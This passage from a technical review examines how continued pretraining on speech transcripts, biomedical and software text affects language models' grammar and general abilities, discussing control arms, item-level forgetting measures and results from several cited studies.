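| Continued on noisy domain text | 77.0 | −1.5 | Noise | 67 |

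If $G$ is the general score, the three changes add up to the whole loss:

$$G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{noisy}} = \underbrace{(G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{general}})}_{0.5} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{general}} - G_{\text{clean}})}_{1.0} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{noisy}})}_{1.5} = 3.0.$$

The simplest design would have shown only that domain performance rose 7 points and general performance fell 3. The extra arms also show that training on clean transcripts gives 5 of those 7 points with half the general loss.

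The general-text arm is necessary because restarting training can do harm even when the text stays the same. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on a model pretrained on the Pile, a large general collection of text. Raising the learning rate again and continuing on the Pile increased the model's loss on the Pile by up to 0.1. The same schedule on SlimPajama, another general collection, increased it by 0.35. The schedule therefore accounts for very roughly 0.1 of that increase and the change of text for 0.25, though the 0.1 is a peak and the loss can fall again later. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported a similar rise on unchanged data. Restarting can also lower test accuracy, as every warm-up of the learning rate did in the experiments of *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024).

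Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, separated the same two effects at every step of training. They continued models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on a new dataset, and compared their loss on general text with that of models that stayed on the original data under the same learning-rate schedule. The gap between the two curves is the effect of the change of text. It closely followed the formula

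$$\Delta L = B\left(1 - (1 + E\,S)^{-\beta}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, and $B$, $E$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The gap starts at zero, grows quickly and then levels off towards $B$. Because it depends on $S$, doubling the learning rate has about the same effect on the gap as doubling the number of steps. Two arms with equal tokens but different learning rates have therefore not had equal exposure to the new text.

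The arms are hard to match exactly. The general text should be a fresh sample of the base checkpoint's original training mixture, but many developers don't release theirs. A substitute introduces its own shift in the training text, as the SlimPajama result shows. Clean and noisy transcripts of the same calls also differ in length, because recognition software drops words and punctuation, while the tokenizer may split garbled words into more pieces. If the researcher equalizes the token counts, the two arms cover slightly different sets of calls.

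The estimated effect of noise also applies only to the domain tested. A fourth arm, trained on general text with similar errors added, would show whether noise does as much harm outside that domain.

### Doses, checkpoints and seeds

A dose series varies the share of noisy text while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. If noise causes the loss, the general score should usually fall as the share rises. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* used a dose series of five mixtures, from 0 to 100% junk posts.

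Testing several checkpoints during training is important because loss on general text does not always rise steadily. Wang and colleagues describe three patterns: a continuous rise, a rise followed by a partial recovery, and a rise followed by a fall below the starting value. The third pattern can happen when the base checkpoint had too little pretraining or the new text is similar to the old. A single test midway through training could make temporary damage look lasting.

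Scores in Peña and Herbold's software-text experiments also depended on when they tested. The smaller RoBERTa was 4.6 points below its base checkpoint on SuperGLUE after 3.3 billion tokens, but only 1.2 points below after 11.7 billion. The larger ModernBERT was 1.1 points above its base checkpoint after 2.9 billion tokens, but ended 5.6 points below. Peña and Herbold suggest that forgetting can set in quickly. But by that stage their schedule had cut the learning rate to less than a fifth of its peak, so the weights were probably changing slowly. They also used a single random seed, so an unlucky fine-tuning run could explain much of the drop.

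Repeating each arm with different seeds shows how much scores vary by chance. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 points, the difference between two arms with $n$ runs each has a standard error of $0.6\sqrt{2/n}$. With one run per arm this is 0.85 points, so the hypothetical 1.5-point noise effect is less than two standard errors. With five runs per arm it is 0.38 points, so the effect is about four standard errors. Peña and Herbold's Bayesian signed-rank test measures how consistently a change holds across tasks, so it can't replace repeated training.

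Comparisons between models of different sizes raise a further problem. The number of arithmetic operations in training is approximately

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and $D$ the number of training tokens. With equal tokens, a larger model uses more computation. With equal computation, it sees less domain text. Peña and Herbold tried both. Their fixed computing budget allowed 11.7 billion tokens for the smaller RoBERTa but only 144 million for the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2. If a large model loses less under such a budget, it may simply have had little exposure to the new text.

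### Leaked test questions

The pretraining data of a base checkpoint may have included the general test. Further training on any text can then erase memorized answers, which lowers the score without any loss of ability. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted test questions four times each into the training data of OLMo-7B, a decoder, and its accuracy on those questions rose by an average of 17 percentage points. They then trained it on other text for 13% of the remaining schedule, and 87% of the gain disappeared. A researcher who used the contaminated model as the base checkpoint would have recorded a fall of about 15 points and might have mistaken it for a loss of general ability.

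The general-text arm should reveal this problem, because its score would also fall. Removing leaked questions from the test or writing new ones is still better. For BLiMP, a researcher can generate new pairs from the templates.

Test data leaked into the domain text causes the opposite error by inflating the domain gain. Peña and Herbold removed more than half a million documents that overlapped with their domain benchmark. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), a model that had seen test questions early in continued pretraining lost its visible advantage over a model that had not seen them as training went on, but fine-tuning on the task brought some of it back. Fine-tuned scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE could therefore still reflect an early leak.

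### Counting answers that change

An unchanged average can hide many changed answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions before and after continued pretraining, with these invented results:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 580 | 120 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 110 | 190 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Accuracy can fall by only one point, from 70% to 69%, while 230 of 1,000 answers change between right and wrong. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* defines forgetting as the share of all items that go from right to wrong, which is 12% in this example, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right, which is 11%. The reason to count them separately is that pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable. Learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, and in grammar,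 getting better at placing "only" doesn't make up for getting worse at subject-verb agreement.

Some of these changes are lucky guesses that later went wrong. The paper corrects for them by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Each lucky guess then comes with $k-1$ unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy $a$ has guessed correctly on a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the items. The forgetting expected by chance is

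$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

In the example, the correction is 0.10 × 0.31, or 3.1 percentage points, which reduces forgetting from 12% to 8.9%. A correction of the same size reduces backward transfer from 11% to 7.9%.

This correction can be too small. It assumes that a lucky guess is no more likely to go wrong the second time than any other answer. But if the model guesses at random again, it will be wrong three times out of four. A model that reliably answers 60% of the items correctly and guesses the rest, tested twice with no training in between, will go from right to wrong on 7.5% of the items (0.40 × 0.25 × 0.75). The formula subtracts only 3%, which leaves 4.5% apparent forgetting in a model that hasn't changed. Real models often repeat the same answer, so the true excess is probably smaller. Testing the base checkpoint twice would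 measure it directly.

The correction also doesn't suit minimal pairs, because a model that lacks a rule may consistently favour the wrong sentence instead of guessing. On the BLiMP set where Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 scored 20.9%, the formula would put lucky guesses at 79% of the answers, although only 21% were right. Raw counts, reported with the average score margin, are better for minimal pairs.

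Sampling several generated answers to the same problem can show whether a model's ability has weakened or disappeared. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) did this during reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) of a model that reads text and images. A problem counted as mastered if all 16 sampled answers were right. Of 1,275 later checks of mastered problems, 269 (21%) produced both right and wrong answers. The model's overall accuracy levelled off after about 100 training steps, but the number of problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

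### Forgetting in models adapted to code and mathematics

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* applies item-level counting to the Qwen2.5 Coder models and to a Qwen2.5 model adapted to mathematics. The table gives percentages of all test items, corrected for guessing. "Known before" is the base checkpoint's accuracy minus its estimated lucky guesses, which is the most the model could forget. The share lost is forgetting divided by "known before".

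| Adapted model | Known before | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Share of known answers lost | Forgetting, language tasks | Backward transfer, language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, 3 billion parameters | 50.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 13% | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Coder, 7 billion | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 13% | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 71.8 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 11% | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| Coder, 32 billion | 74.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 9% | 7.4 | 7.8 |
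| Math, 7 billion | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 21% | 11.3 | 6.1 |

In the coding models, gains offset more than half of the forgetting, so the change in average accuracy understates the losses. The paper concludes that larger models forget slightly less. The raw figures don't show this clearly, since forgetting rises from 3 to 14 billion parameters before it falls. But larger models also answered more questions correctly to begin with, and the share of those correct answers they lost declines from 13% to 9% as model size increases.

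The mathematics model forgot considerably more than the coding model of the same size. Its largest loss was in liberal arts subjects such as history and law, where it had 20.0% forgetting and only 1.6% backward transfer. A tighter token limit may have contributed, because this model could use only 4,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer, while the others could use 32,000.

Some of the forgetting in the table is probably random variation, since the models sampled their answers and could respond differently each time. In the same study, INTELLECT-2 showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer, even though its testers believed it had barely changed from its starting point. Random variation could be larger in weaker models because they guess more often.

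The language tasks provide only indirect evidence about grammar. They include detecting sarcasm, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing a plausible next sentence and finding translation errors. Only one, which tests adjective order, is mainly about grammar. The study compares finished models with their base checkpoints and has no control arms, so it can't determine how much of the forgetting comes from code or mathematics and how much from the training recipe.

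### Forgetting measured by loss and by tasks

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, measured forgetting in two ways when they adapted recent decoders to legal and German text. Their loss-based measure uses held-out general text from several sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code. For each source $o$, it takes the increase in loss from the base checkpoint to the adapted model, and weights it by the source's share $w_o$ of the general text:

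$$F_{\text{loss}} = \sum_o w_o \max\left(0,\ \ell_{\text{adapted}}(o) - \ell_{\text{base}}(o)\right).$$

The task-based measure averages the falls in accuracy over four groups of abilities: factual knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability. If $a(c)$ is the accuracy in group $c$,

$$F_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c} \max\left(0,\ a_{\text{base}}(c) - a_{\text{adapted}}(c)\right).$$

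Both formulas count an improvement as zero, so a gain in one ability can't cancel a loss in another. Suppose a model gains 6 points in reasoning and loses 6 in multilingual ability. The average change is zero, but the task-based measure of forgetting is 1.5 points, which is more useful to someone who needs the model to work in several languages. Gains and losses can still cancel within a group, because Thede and colleagues average its tasks before they compare the models.

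Ignoring gains also biases the measure upwards. If true performance is unchanged and each group's measured difference varies randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected forgetting is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4 points when $\sigma$ is 1. Reporting the ordinary average as well helps readers judge small values. Thede and colleagues ran each condition once and warn against reading much into small differences.

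The two measures can conflict sharply. The table shows results for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model adapted to legal text. Some versions used replay, which mixes general text into the training data. Others are weighted averages of the parameters of the base checkpoint and the model trained only on legal text.

| Version | Loss on legal text (1.492 before) | Loss-based forgetting | Task-based forgetting, points |
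|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text only | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% general text | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% general text | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Average, 40% adapted weights | 1.100 | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| Average, 60% adapted weights | 1.013 | 0.256 | 3.0 |

The version with 10% general text and the average with 40% adapted weights have nearly the same loss-based forgetting, but task-based forgetting is 6.7 points for the first and 0.5 for the second. The average with 60% adapted weights has three times the loss-based forgetting of the version with 20% general text, but less task-based forgetting. Increased loss on general text is therefore an unreliable measure of lost ability, at least when comparing models produced in different ways.

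Neither measure isolates grammar. A model could score zero on task-based forgetting and still have got worse at agreement or word order, because none of the four groups tests these directly. A researcher could apply the same formula to the fall in accuracy on each of BLiMP's 12 phenomena.

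## Results from training on speech transcripts

Direct evidence on speech transcripts is scarce. Two studies from 2021 and 2022 continued the pretraining of small encoders on ASR transcripts, but neither compared the base checkpoint and the adapted model on the same grammar test. Nobody appears to have published BLiMP or GLUE scores for a recent model before and after continued pretraining on transcripts. The available results cover word prediction, parsing, and the grammar that small models learn from transcripts alone.

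### A French encoder continued on broadcast news

Hervé, Pelloin and colleagues (2022) transcribed 350,000 hours of French television and radio news from 2013 to 2020 for *Using ASR-Generated Text for Spoken Language Modeling*. Their speech recognition system had word error rates of 9 to 12% on broadcast test sets. It produced 3.5 billion words without capitals or punctuation. They split this text into sentence-like pieces using software that detects who is speaking.

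The researchers continued pretraining the lower-case version of FlauBERT, a French encoder with 137 million parameters trained on 71 gigabytes of written text, on the 19 gigabytes of transcripts. They also trained three models from random weights. One used a balanced mixture of transcripts and written text, with punctuation and capitals removed from the written part. The other two used only transcripts, one with FlauBERT's tokenizer and one with a new tokenizer built from the transcripts.

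In the first test, the models predicted hidden tokens in texts that none of them had trained on. The table gives the percentage of these tokens that each model predicted correctly.

| Test text | FlauBERT | Continued on transcripts | Mixed, from scratch | Transcripts only, FlauBERT's tokenizer | Transcripts only, new tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written news dispatches, 2021 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 48.6 |
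| Parliament under President Sarkozy | 64.9 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 60.0 | 58.8 |
| Parliament under President Macron | 64.6 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| Videos and interviews, ASR transcripts | 40.2 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| Videos and interviews, human transcripts | 57.0 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 56.9 | 56.3 |

The mixed model and the last model have their own tokenizers, so they predicted different tokens and their scores are only roughly comparable with the others. FlauBERT and the continued model share a tokenizer, and comparing these two is the only way the study measures the effect of continued pretraining.

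The continued model improved most on ASR transcripts, gaining 7.8 points, compared with only 2.4 on human transcripts of the same recordings. Since the subjects were the same, roughly two-thirds of the ASR gain probably came from adapting to the form of ASR text, including its errors and odd sentence breaks. Hervé and colleagues think differences in how the two versions were divided into sentences clearly affected the scores.

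The 2-point gain on written news is more surprising, because news dispatches are edited prose and the new training text was not. Hervé and colleagues attribute the gain to subject matter, since the transcripts came from news programmes and covered much the same people, places and events as the dispatches. For example, a model can learn from a broadcast which minister's name tends to follow "the minister of finance", which also helps it predict a written article. The mixed model had a more direct advantage, because its written training text included earlier dispatches from the same news agency.

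The results on parliamentary debates fit this explanation. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on debates from the Sarkozy years, which ended before the broadcasts began, but by only 0.3 points on debates from the Macron years, which overlap with the broadcasts. These differences are small, however, and Hervé and colleagues trained each model only once. They found no significant difference on the debates among the three models that had trained on written text.

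Topical overlap could also hide a loss of accuracy on other words. Suppose a tenth of the hidden tokens in the dispatches are names and topical words. If accuracy on these rose by 30 points and accuracy on all the other tokens fell by 1, total accuracy would still rise by 2.1 points, close to the actual gain. Hervé and colleagues also don't report whether the dispatches kept their punctuation. If they didn't, some of the gain may come from practice with unpunctuated text.

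These results look better than those of Gururangan and colleagues, whose four adapted models all became worse at predicting general text. But they tested on a broad sample resembling the original training material, whereas the French tests covered news, politics, educational videos and interviews. The French study therefore shows that continued pretraining on billions of words of ASR text need not harm the prediction of written text on familiar subjects, though the model might have done worse on a novel or a legal contract.

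### A parsing gap that full stops nearly closed

Hervé and colleagues also tested syntax by using their models to supply word vectors to a dependency parser. For each word, the parser finds the word it depends on, called its governor, and labels the relation between the two. In "the dogs sleep", for example, "the" depends on "dogs" as its determiner. The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which the parser gets both the governor and the label right.

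The parser was trained and tested on human-corrected transcripts of spoken French, including family dinners, work meetings and phone calls. It trained on about 135,000 words while the language models stayed frozen. The table shows the main results on 29,529 test words.

| Source of the word vectors | Labelled attachment score | Part-of-speech accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, parser learns its own | 84.92 | 94.51 |
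| FlauBERT | 85.55 | 93.36 |
| Mixed model | 86.33 | 94.43 |
| Transcripts only, FlauBERT's tokenizer | 87.65 | 95.55 |
| FlauBERT, with full stops added | 87.48 | 95.03 |

Without full stops, FlauBERT raised the labelled attachment score only 0.6 points above that of a parser with no pretrained vectors, and it lowered part-of-speech accuracy. The model trained only on transcripts scored 2.1 points higher than FlauBERT on labelled attachment, even though it had learned from broadcast news and the test consisted mostly of everyday conversation. With this many test words, the standard error of each score is about 0.2 points if we treat the words as independent, so chance in the choice of test sentences can't explain the gap.

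FlauBERT's lower parsing score on speech transcripts was mainly due to missing punctuation, rather than a poor grasp of spoken syntax. FlauBERT had learned from punctuated text, and its vectors were much less useful without punctuation. Hervé and colleagues tested this by adding a full stop to every sentence before FlauBERT processed the text, then removing it before the parser ran. This raised the labelled attachment score to 87.48 and closed 92% of the gap.

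The comparison isn't quite even, because the full stops gave FlauBERT sentence boundaries that human annotators had identified. FlauBERT processed the conversations in chunks of 512 tokens, which would not otherwise have shown where each sentence ended. The transcript-only model never received these boundaries. It might have scored higher with full stops, or lower, since its training text contained none. Either way, most of FlauBERT's initial deficit came from the form of the input rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge.

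A second test also suggests that the written-text model, FlauBERT, handled the form of transcripts poorly. This time Hervé and colleagues fine-tuned the models to sort transcribed news items into 14 categories, such as sport or French politics. After one pass through the training items, FlauBERT scored about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly level with a simple classifier based on word counts. Several more passes largely made up for the lack of transcripts in its pretraining, raising its score to 0.81, close to the 0.82 of the models whose pretraining included them.

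The one clear disadvantage of transcripts was their limited vocabulary. The recognition system could output only words from a fixed list of 160,000, so the transcript-only model never trained on any others. On words outside the list, mostly swear words, proper names and tokenization artefacts, its labelled attachment score was 73.7, 14.0 points below its overall score. FlauBERT scored 74.1 on the same words, 11.5 points below its overall score. The disadvantage was modest, since the transcript-only model was still slightly better at finding these words' governors when labels were ignored (82.8 against 82.2).

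Neither the parsing test nor the classification test included the continued model, so they can't show what FlauBERT lost or kept when its pretraining continued. They compare written text with transcripts as training material. For example, FlauBERT could have learned the rare words from written text before continued pretraining, but the study doesn't establish whether it retained them. Hervé and colleagues also acknowledge that they had not yet tested their models on standard written-language tasks like those used to evaluate the original FlauBERT.

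### RoBERTa continued on call-centre transcripts

Kumar and colleagues tested a continued model on syntax, but most of their 2021 study examined what the model had gained. They continued pretraining RoBERTa on transcripts of 1,000 hours of real conversations from a private collection and 960 hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, so nearly half the audio was prose read aloud. They then froze the model and trained probes to detect features of phone calls from the words alone. The F1 scores below combine how many cases a probe finds with how often its detections are correct.

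| Feature to detect | RoBERTa | Continued on typed chat | Continued on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause longer than five seconds | 72.5 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Fillers, repetitions and false starts | 65.2 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| Two people talking at once | 81.5 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| Speaker's role in the call | 78.5 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Whether a word is a recognition error | 68.6 | 72.4 | 73.3 |

The model given continued pretraining on transcripts did best on every feature. But continued pretraining on typed chat produced more than half of that improvement over RoBERTa on every feature except the speaker's role. This was true even for detecting speech recognition errors, which typed chat does not contain. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on dialogue in general.

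This table includes the base checkpoint, RoBERTa, so it shows what the model gained from continued pretraining. The syntax test omits RoBERTa, so the scores for dependency links (31.4 for the transcript model and 34.9 for the chat model) don't show whether either model is worse than RoBERTa at identifying them.

The test relied on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from some words when it processes others. RoBERTa has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights between words. For each grammatical relation, Kumar and colleagues checked how often the word with the most weight in a head was the correct one. The overall scores are low, presumably because no single head handles every relation. The differences between the two models varied greatly across relations:

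| Relation | Continued on typed chat | Continued on transcripts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and its noun | 78.6 | 54.2 | −24.4 |
| Verb and its clause ("said that …") | 54.2 | 35.0 | −19.2 |
| Possessor and its noun | 83.9 | 68.4 | −15.5 |
| Words joined by "and" or "or" | 59.0 | 43.8 | −15.2 |
| Determiner and its noun | 87.1 | 78.8 | −8.3 |
| Subject and its verb | 56.4 | 54.1 | −2.3 |
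| Auxiliary and its verb | 81.4 | 82.1 | +0.7 |

The transcript model did worse on about 82% of all relations, so the decline was widespread. However, the test sentences came from the Penn Treebank, which is edited and punctuated, whereas the call transcripts had no punctuation. Spelling may also explain the largest difference. Kumar and colleagues' sample transcripts write numbers as words, as in "ninety five dollars", while edited text often uses digits. A model adapted to transcripts could therefore do badly on "$95" without having lost the ability to relate numbers to the nouns they modify. The model was only slightly worse on the relation between subject and verb, which matters most for agreement.

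Kumar and colleagues suggest that the model learned to disregard dependency links because its training text was ungrammatical and unpunctuated. Their experiment doesn't separate those two causes, and the French results show how much punctuation alone can matter. Attention weights are also an indirect measure of grammatical ability, because continued pretraining could spread a relation across several heads, lowering the best single head's score without making the model worse at grammar.

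The other linguistic test offers no evidence that training on transcripts did more harm than training on chat. It measured whether the models' attention linked an answer such as "ninth march ninety four" to the earlier request for a date of birth. The transcript model scored 10.2% and the chat model 8.0%. Both scores rose to around 40% after extra training in judging whether one turn follows another, so they were probably low at first because neither model had learned to connect separate turns.

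Results on Switchboard, a collection of phone conversations, again depended on how closely the test resembled the training text. The chat model was better at identifying the purpose of a turn, such as asking a question (68.7 against 67.0), while the transcript model was better at finding disfluencies (72.0 against 68.4). Kumar and colleagues point out that most of the text in the first task was grammatical and punctuated, like the chat text.

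### How much syntax transcripts can teach

Continued pretraining on transcripts could make a model worse at handling constructions for which the transcripts contain little evidence. Experiments that train models from scratch on transcripts can measure how much evidence the transcripts provide. Many of these experiments use CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children transcribed by people. Human transcription avoids speech recognition errors, so the results largely isolate the effect of conversational language.

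Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared CHILDES with equal amounts of Wikipedia text in English (4.3 million words), French (2.3 million) and German (3.8 million). They trained small encoders and decoders with three random seeds each and tested them on minimal pairs from BLiMP; Zorro, an English benchmark with simpler vocabulary suited to child-directed speech; and CLAMS, which tests subject-verb agreement in several languages. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

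| Test | Decoder, child-directed speech | Decoder, Wikipedia | Encoder, child-directed speech | Encoder, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 61 | 61 | 59 | 59 |
| Zorro | 76 | 69 | 66 | 67 |
| CLAMS, English | 60 | 71 | 57 | 63 |
| CLAMS, French | 64 | 80 | 59 | 69 |
| CLAMS, German | 69 | 81 | 70 | 75 |

Models trained on transcripts and models trained on Wikipedia did equally well on BLiMP. Decoders did better on Zorro when trained on transcripts, while training on Wikipedia gave better results on agreement in all three languages. Part of the transcripts' advantage on Zorro came from constructions that involve questions, which make up 40% of the English transcripts.

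Vocabulary could explain some of these differences, because a model that has rarely seen "surgeon" in training is unlikely to handle "the surgeon laughs" well. Padovani and colleagues therefore wrote new agreement pairs using words that occur in both training sets, from rare to common. They based one version on word frequencies in the transcripts and another on those in Wikipedia. Vocabulary was not the main reason for the gap, since the decoders trained on Wikipedia were ahead even on the transcript-based version, with 72% against 63% in English, 86% against 78% in French and 83% against 73% in German.

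The sentence structure of speech transcripts may make agreement harder to learn. The English transcripts averaged 6 words per sentence, compared with 25 for Wikipedia. Short sentences seldom separate a subject from its verb, so training on them does little to teach agreement across intervening words. Child-directed speech is also repetitive, so a model can rely more on memorized phrases. It contains some agreement errors too, such as bare verb forms where English requires an "-s".

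With more text, models trained on transcripts did about as well on the Zorro benchmark as models trained on Wikipedia. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa from scratch on about 24.5 million words from each of five sources.

| Training text | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES transcripts | 78.3 | 58.4 |
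| Wikipedia | 78.2 | 60.8 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0 | 62.6 |
| Conversations written by GPT-4 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Mixture of speech, stories and Wikipedia | 82.9 | 59.4 |

The GPT-2 results suggest that conversational form doesn't prevent a model from learning basic grammar. GPT-2 scored higher when trained on subtitles, which are mostly dialogue, than on Wikipedia, and it scored the same on CHILDES as on Wikipedia. RoBERTa did much worse on everything except the synthetic conversations, and its score on the mixture had a standard deviation of almost 5 points across two runs. Feng and colleagues suggest that the synthetic text may have helped because it contains no disfluencies or garbled words. That text was also more varied than CHILDES and came in complete conversations short enough to process whole, so the comparison doesn't isolate any effect of noise.

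Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, obtained weaker results from dialogue alone. They trained a 135-million-parameter decoder on 10 million words of CHILDES, in groups of three consecutive turns. It scored 56.1% on BLiMP, 65.5% on Zorro and 51.8 on a selection of GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. A baseline trained on a broader mixture of text scored 72.2%, 77.7% and 67.9. The dialogue model beat the baseline only at tracking what happens to things through a text (31% against 28%) and at choosing a child's real reply over a random one (64% against 58%), a task close to its training. The baseline also had a different training procedure, so not all of the 16-point difference on BLiMP can be attributed to the dialogue data.

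All these experiments used transcripts made by people. Popa and colleagues instead used Romanian video captions, in which software produced 97.5% of the words. They compared training on a million words of captions with training on a million words from a mixture of child-directed speech, children's books and subtitles. On their larger set of minimal pairs, GPT-2 scored 62% with captions and 68% with the mixture. A model that combines masked-word and next-word prediction scored 67% with captions and 71% with the mixture.

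The captions were therefore somewhat less useful per word, but recognition errors are not clearly the reason. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous two showed a similar gap, scoring 54% with captions and 59% with the mixture. At least some of the mixture's advantage may therefore come from common short word sequences that also occur in the test sentences. *GSLM2* likewise found that a text model's scores on grammatical minimal pairs were similar whether it was trained on ASR transcripts or correct ones. The Romanian captions are also unusually tidy for speech, because 82% of the words came from dubbed programmes with scripted dialogue.

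Transcripts can evidently teach a good deal of syntax, though narrow and repetitive ones teach less about agreement than encyclopedia articles do. This makes a model less likely to lose its grammar wholesale during continued pretraining, since the new text still contains most common constructions. Rarer constructions are more at risk. The evidence transfers only loosely, because speech to two-year-olds is much simpler than a business call, and the French broadcast transcripts were about 800 times the size of the English CHILDES set that Padovani and colleagues used. The models were also trained from scratch, so the results don't measure how easily a model loses grammar it already has.

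### Recent decoders

In *DACP*, the closest recent work, Fu, Khasanova and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral 0.3 (7 billion) on automatic transcripts of business calls. They selected 25 million calls, about 25 billion tokens, favoring varied vocabulary, and added 25 billion tokens of educational web text as replay. They then fine-tuned the base checkpoints and the adapted models on the same instructions and compared their summaries.

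The adapted models wrote better summaries. On lists of follow-up tasks from company calls, Mistral's overlap with reference answers rose from 54.0 to 57.4 and Llama's from 56.3 to 56.8. Gains were larger on a public set of meetings, where Mistral rose from 8.8 to 23.4 and Llama from 18.4 to 23.6. Fu and colleagues say the models maintain "strong generalization and robustness", but they tested only conversation summarization and task extraction, not grammar or general language understanding.

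Even if they had run BLiMP, a stable score would have been hard to interpret. Half the training tokens were clean general text, and the learning rate of 0.000002 was a fifth of the peak that Peña and Herbold used. Either could have prevented damage from the transcripts. A useful follow-up would add a model trained without the clean text and test all versions on minimal pairs before instruction fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning might repair any damage.

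Much larger losses appear in models that learn to process sound, but this is a different kind of training. An ASR transcript consists of ordinary words, whereas many speech models add thousands of audio tokens, codes for short stretches of sound, to a text model's vocabulary. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to recognize speech, produce it and answer spoken questions. Its accuracy on one set of written questions fell from 70.0% to 14.3%, but only to 66.3% with a little replay. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, found average losses of 2 to 14 points on written tasks in four existing speech models, and none in two models that they trained to match the original text model's predictions. Some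 of the apparent loss can also come from the new tokens. In *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (2026), two models adapted for speech recognition assigned 52% and 78% of their probability to special recognition tokens when they processed plain text, which greatly worsened their perplexity. Their perplexity remained much higher than the original model's even after a correction for this. These studies tested factual questions, reasoning, instruction-following and perplexity, and they changed the model's task as well as its data, so their losses are poor estimates of how training on text transcripts would affect a model's grammar.

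## Results from training on biomedical, clinical and software text

Researchers have run GLUE and SuperGLUE on models before and after training on biomedical and software text, so the evidence here is more direct than for speech transcripts. Three studies included the smaller version of RoBERTa, and each found that it lost about five points on a general test after training on roughly three to four billion tokens. Their overall results differ more. Two of the studies, both from 2020, found clear losses in small encoders, while Peña and Herbold's July 2026 study of 16 models found an average change of zero.

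### BERT and BioBERT

In *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020) made an early case that domain-specific pretraining can erode general linguistic competence. They fine-tuned BERT and BioBERT on all nine GLUE tasks. The CoLA scores are Matthews correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | What the model judges | BERT | BioBERT | Change |
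|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 53.52 | 28.17 | −25.35 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable | 57.82 | 37.78 | −20.04 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 64.98 | 60.29 | −4.69 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 92.09 | 89.68 | −2.41 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 90.79 | 89.79 | −1.00 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 84.01 | 83.19 | −0.82 |
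| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 88.13 | 87.40 | −0.73 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 87.49 | 86.96 | −0.53 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 86.74 | 88.44 | +1.70 |

Two tasks account for most of the decline, and scores on the other seven fell by only 1.2 points on average. The largest fall, on WNLI, is close to meaningless. The development set has only 71 examples, and the number answered correctly fell from 38 to 20. *GLUE* (2018) also warns that some of the set's sentences occur in the training set with the opposite label, so a model that memorizes the training examples gets them wrong. BioBERT's score, far below chance, suggests that it memorized more of those examples, which isn't evidence of weaker linguistic competence.

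The fall on RTE is also doubtful. TensorFlow lists 277 validation examples, so BERT got 180 right and BioBERT 167. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, also fine-tuned BERT on RTE and reported a score of 61.01, which means 169 right. Repeating the fine-tuning of BERT could therefore remove most of the gap.

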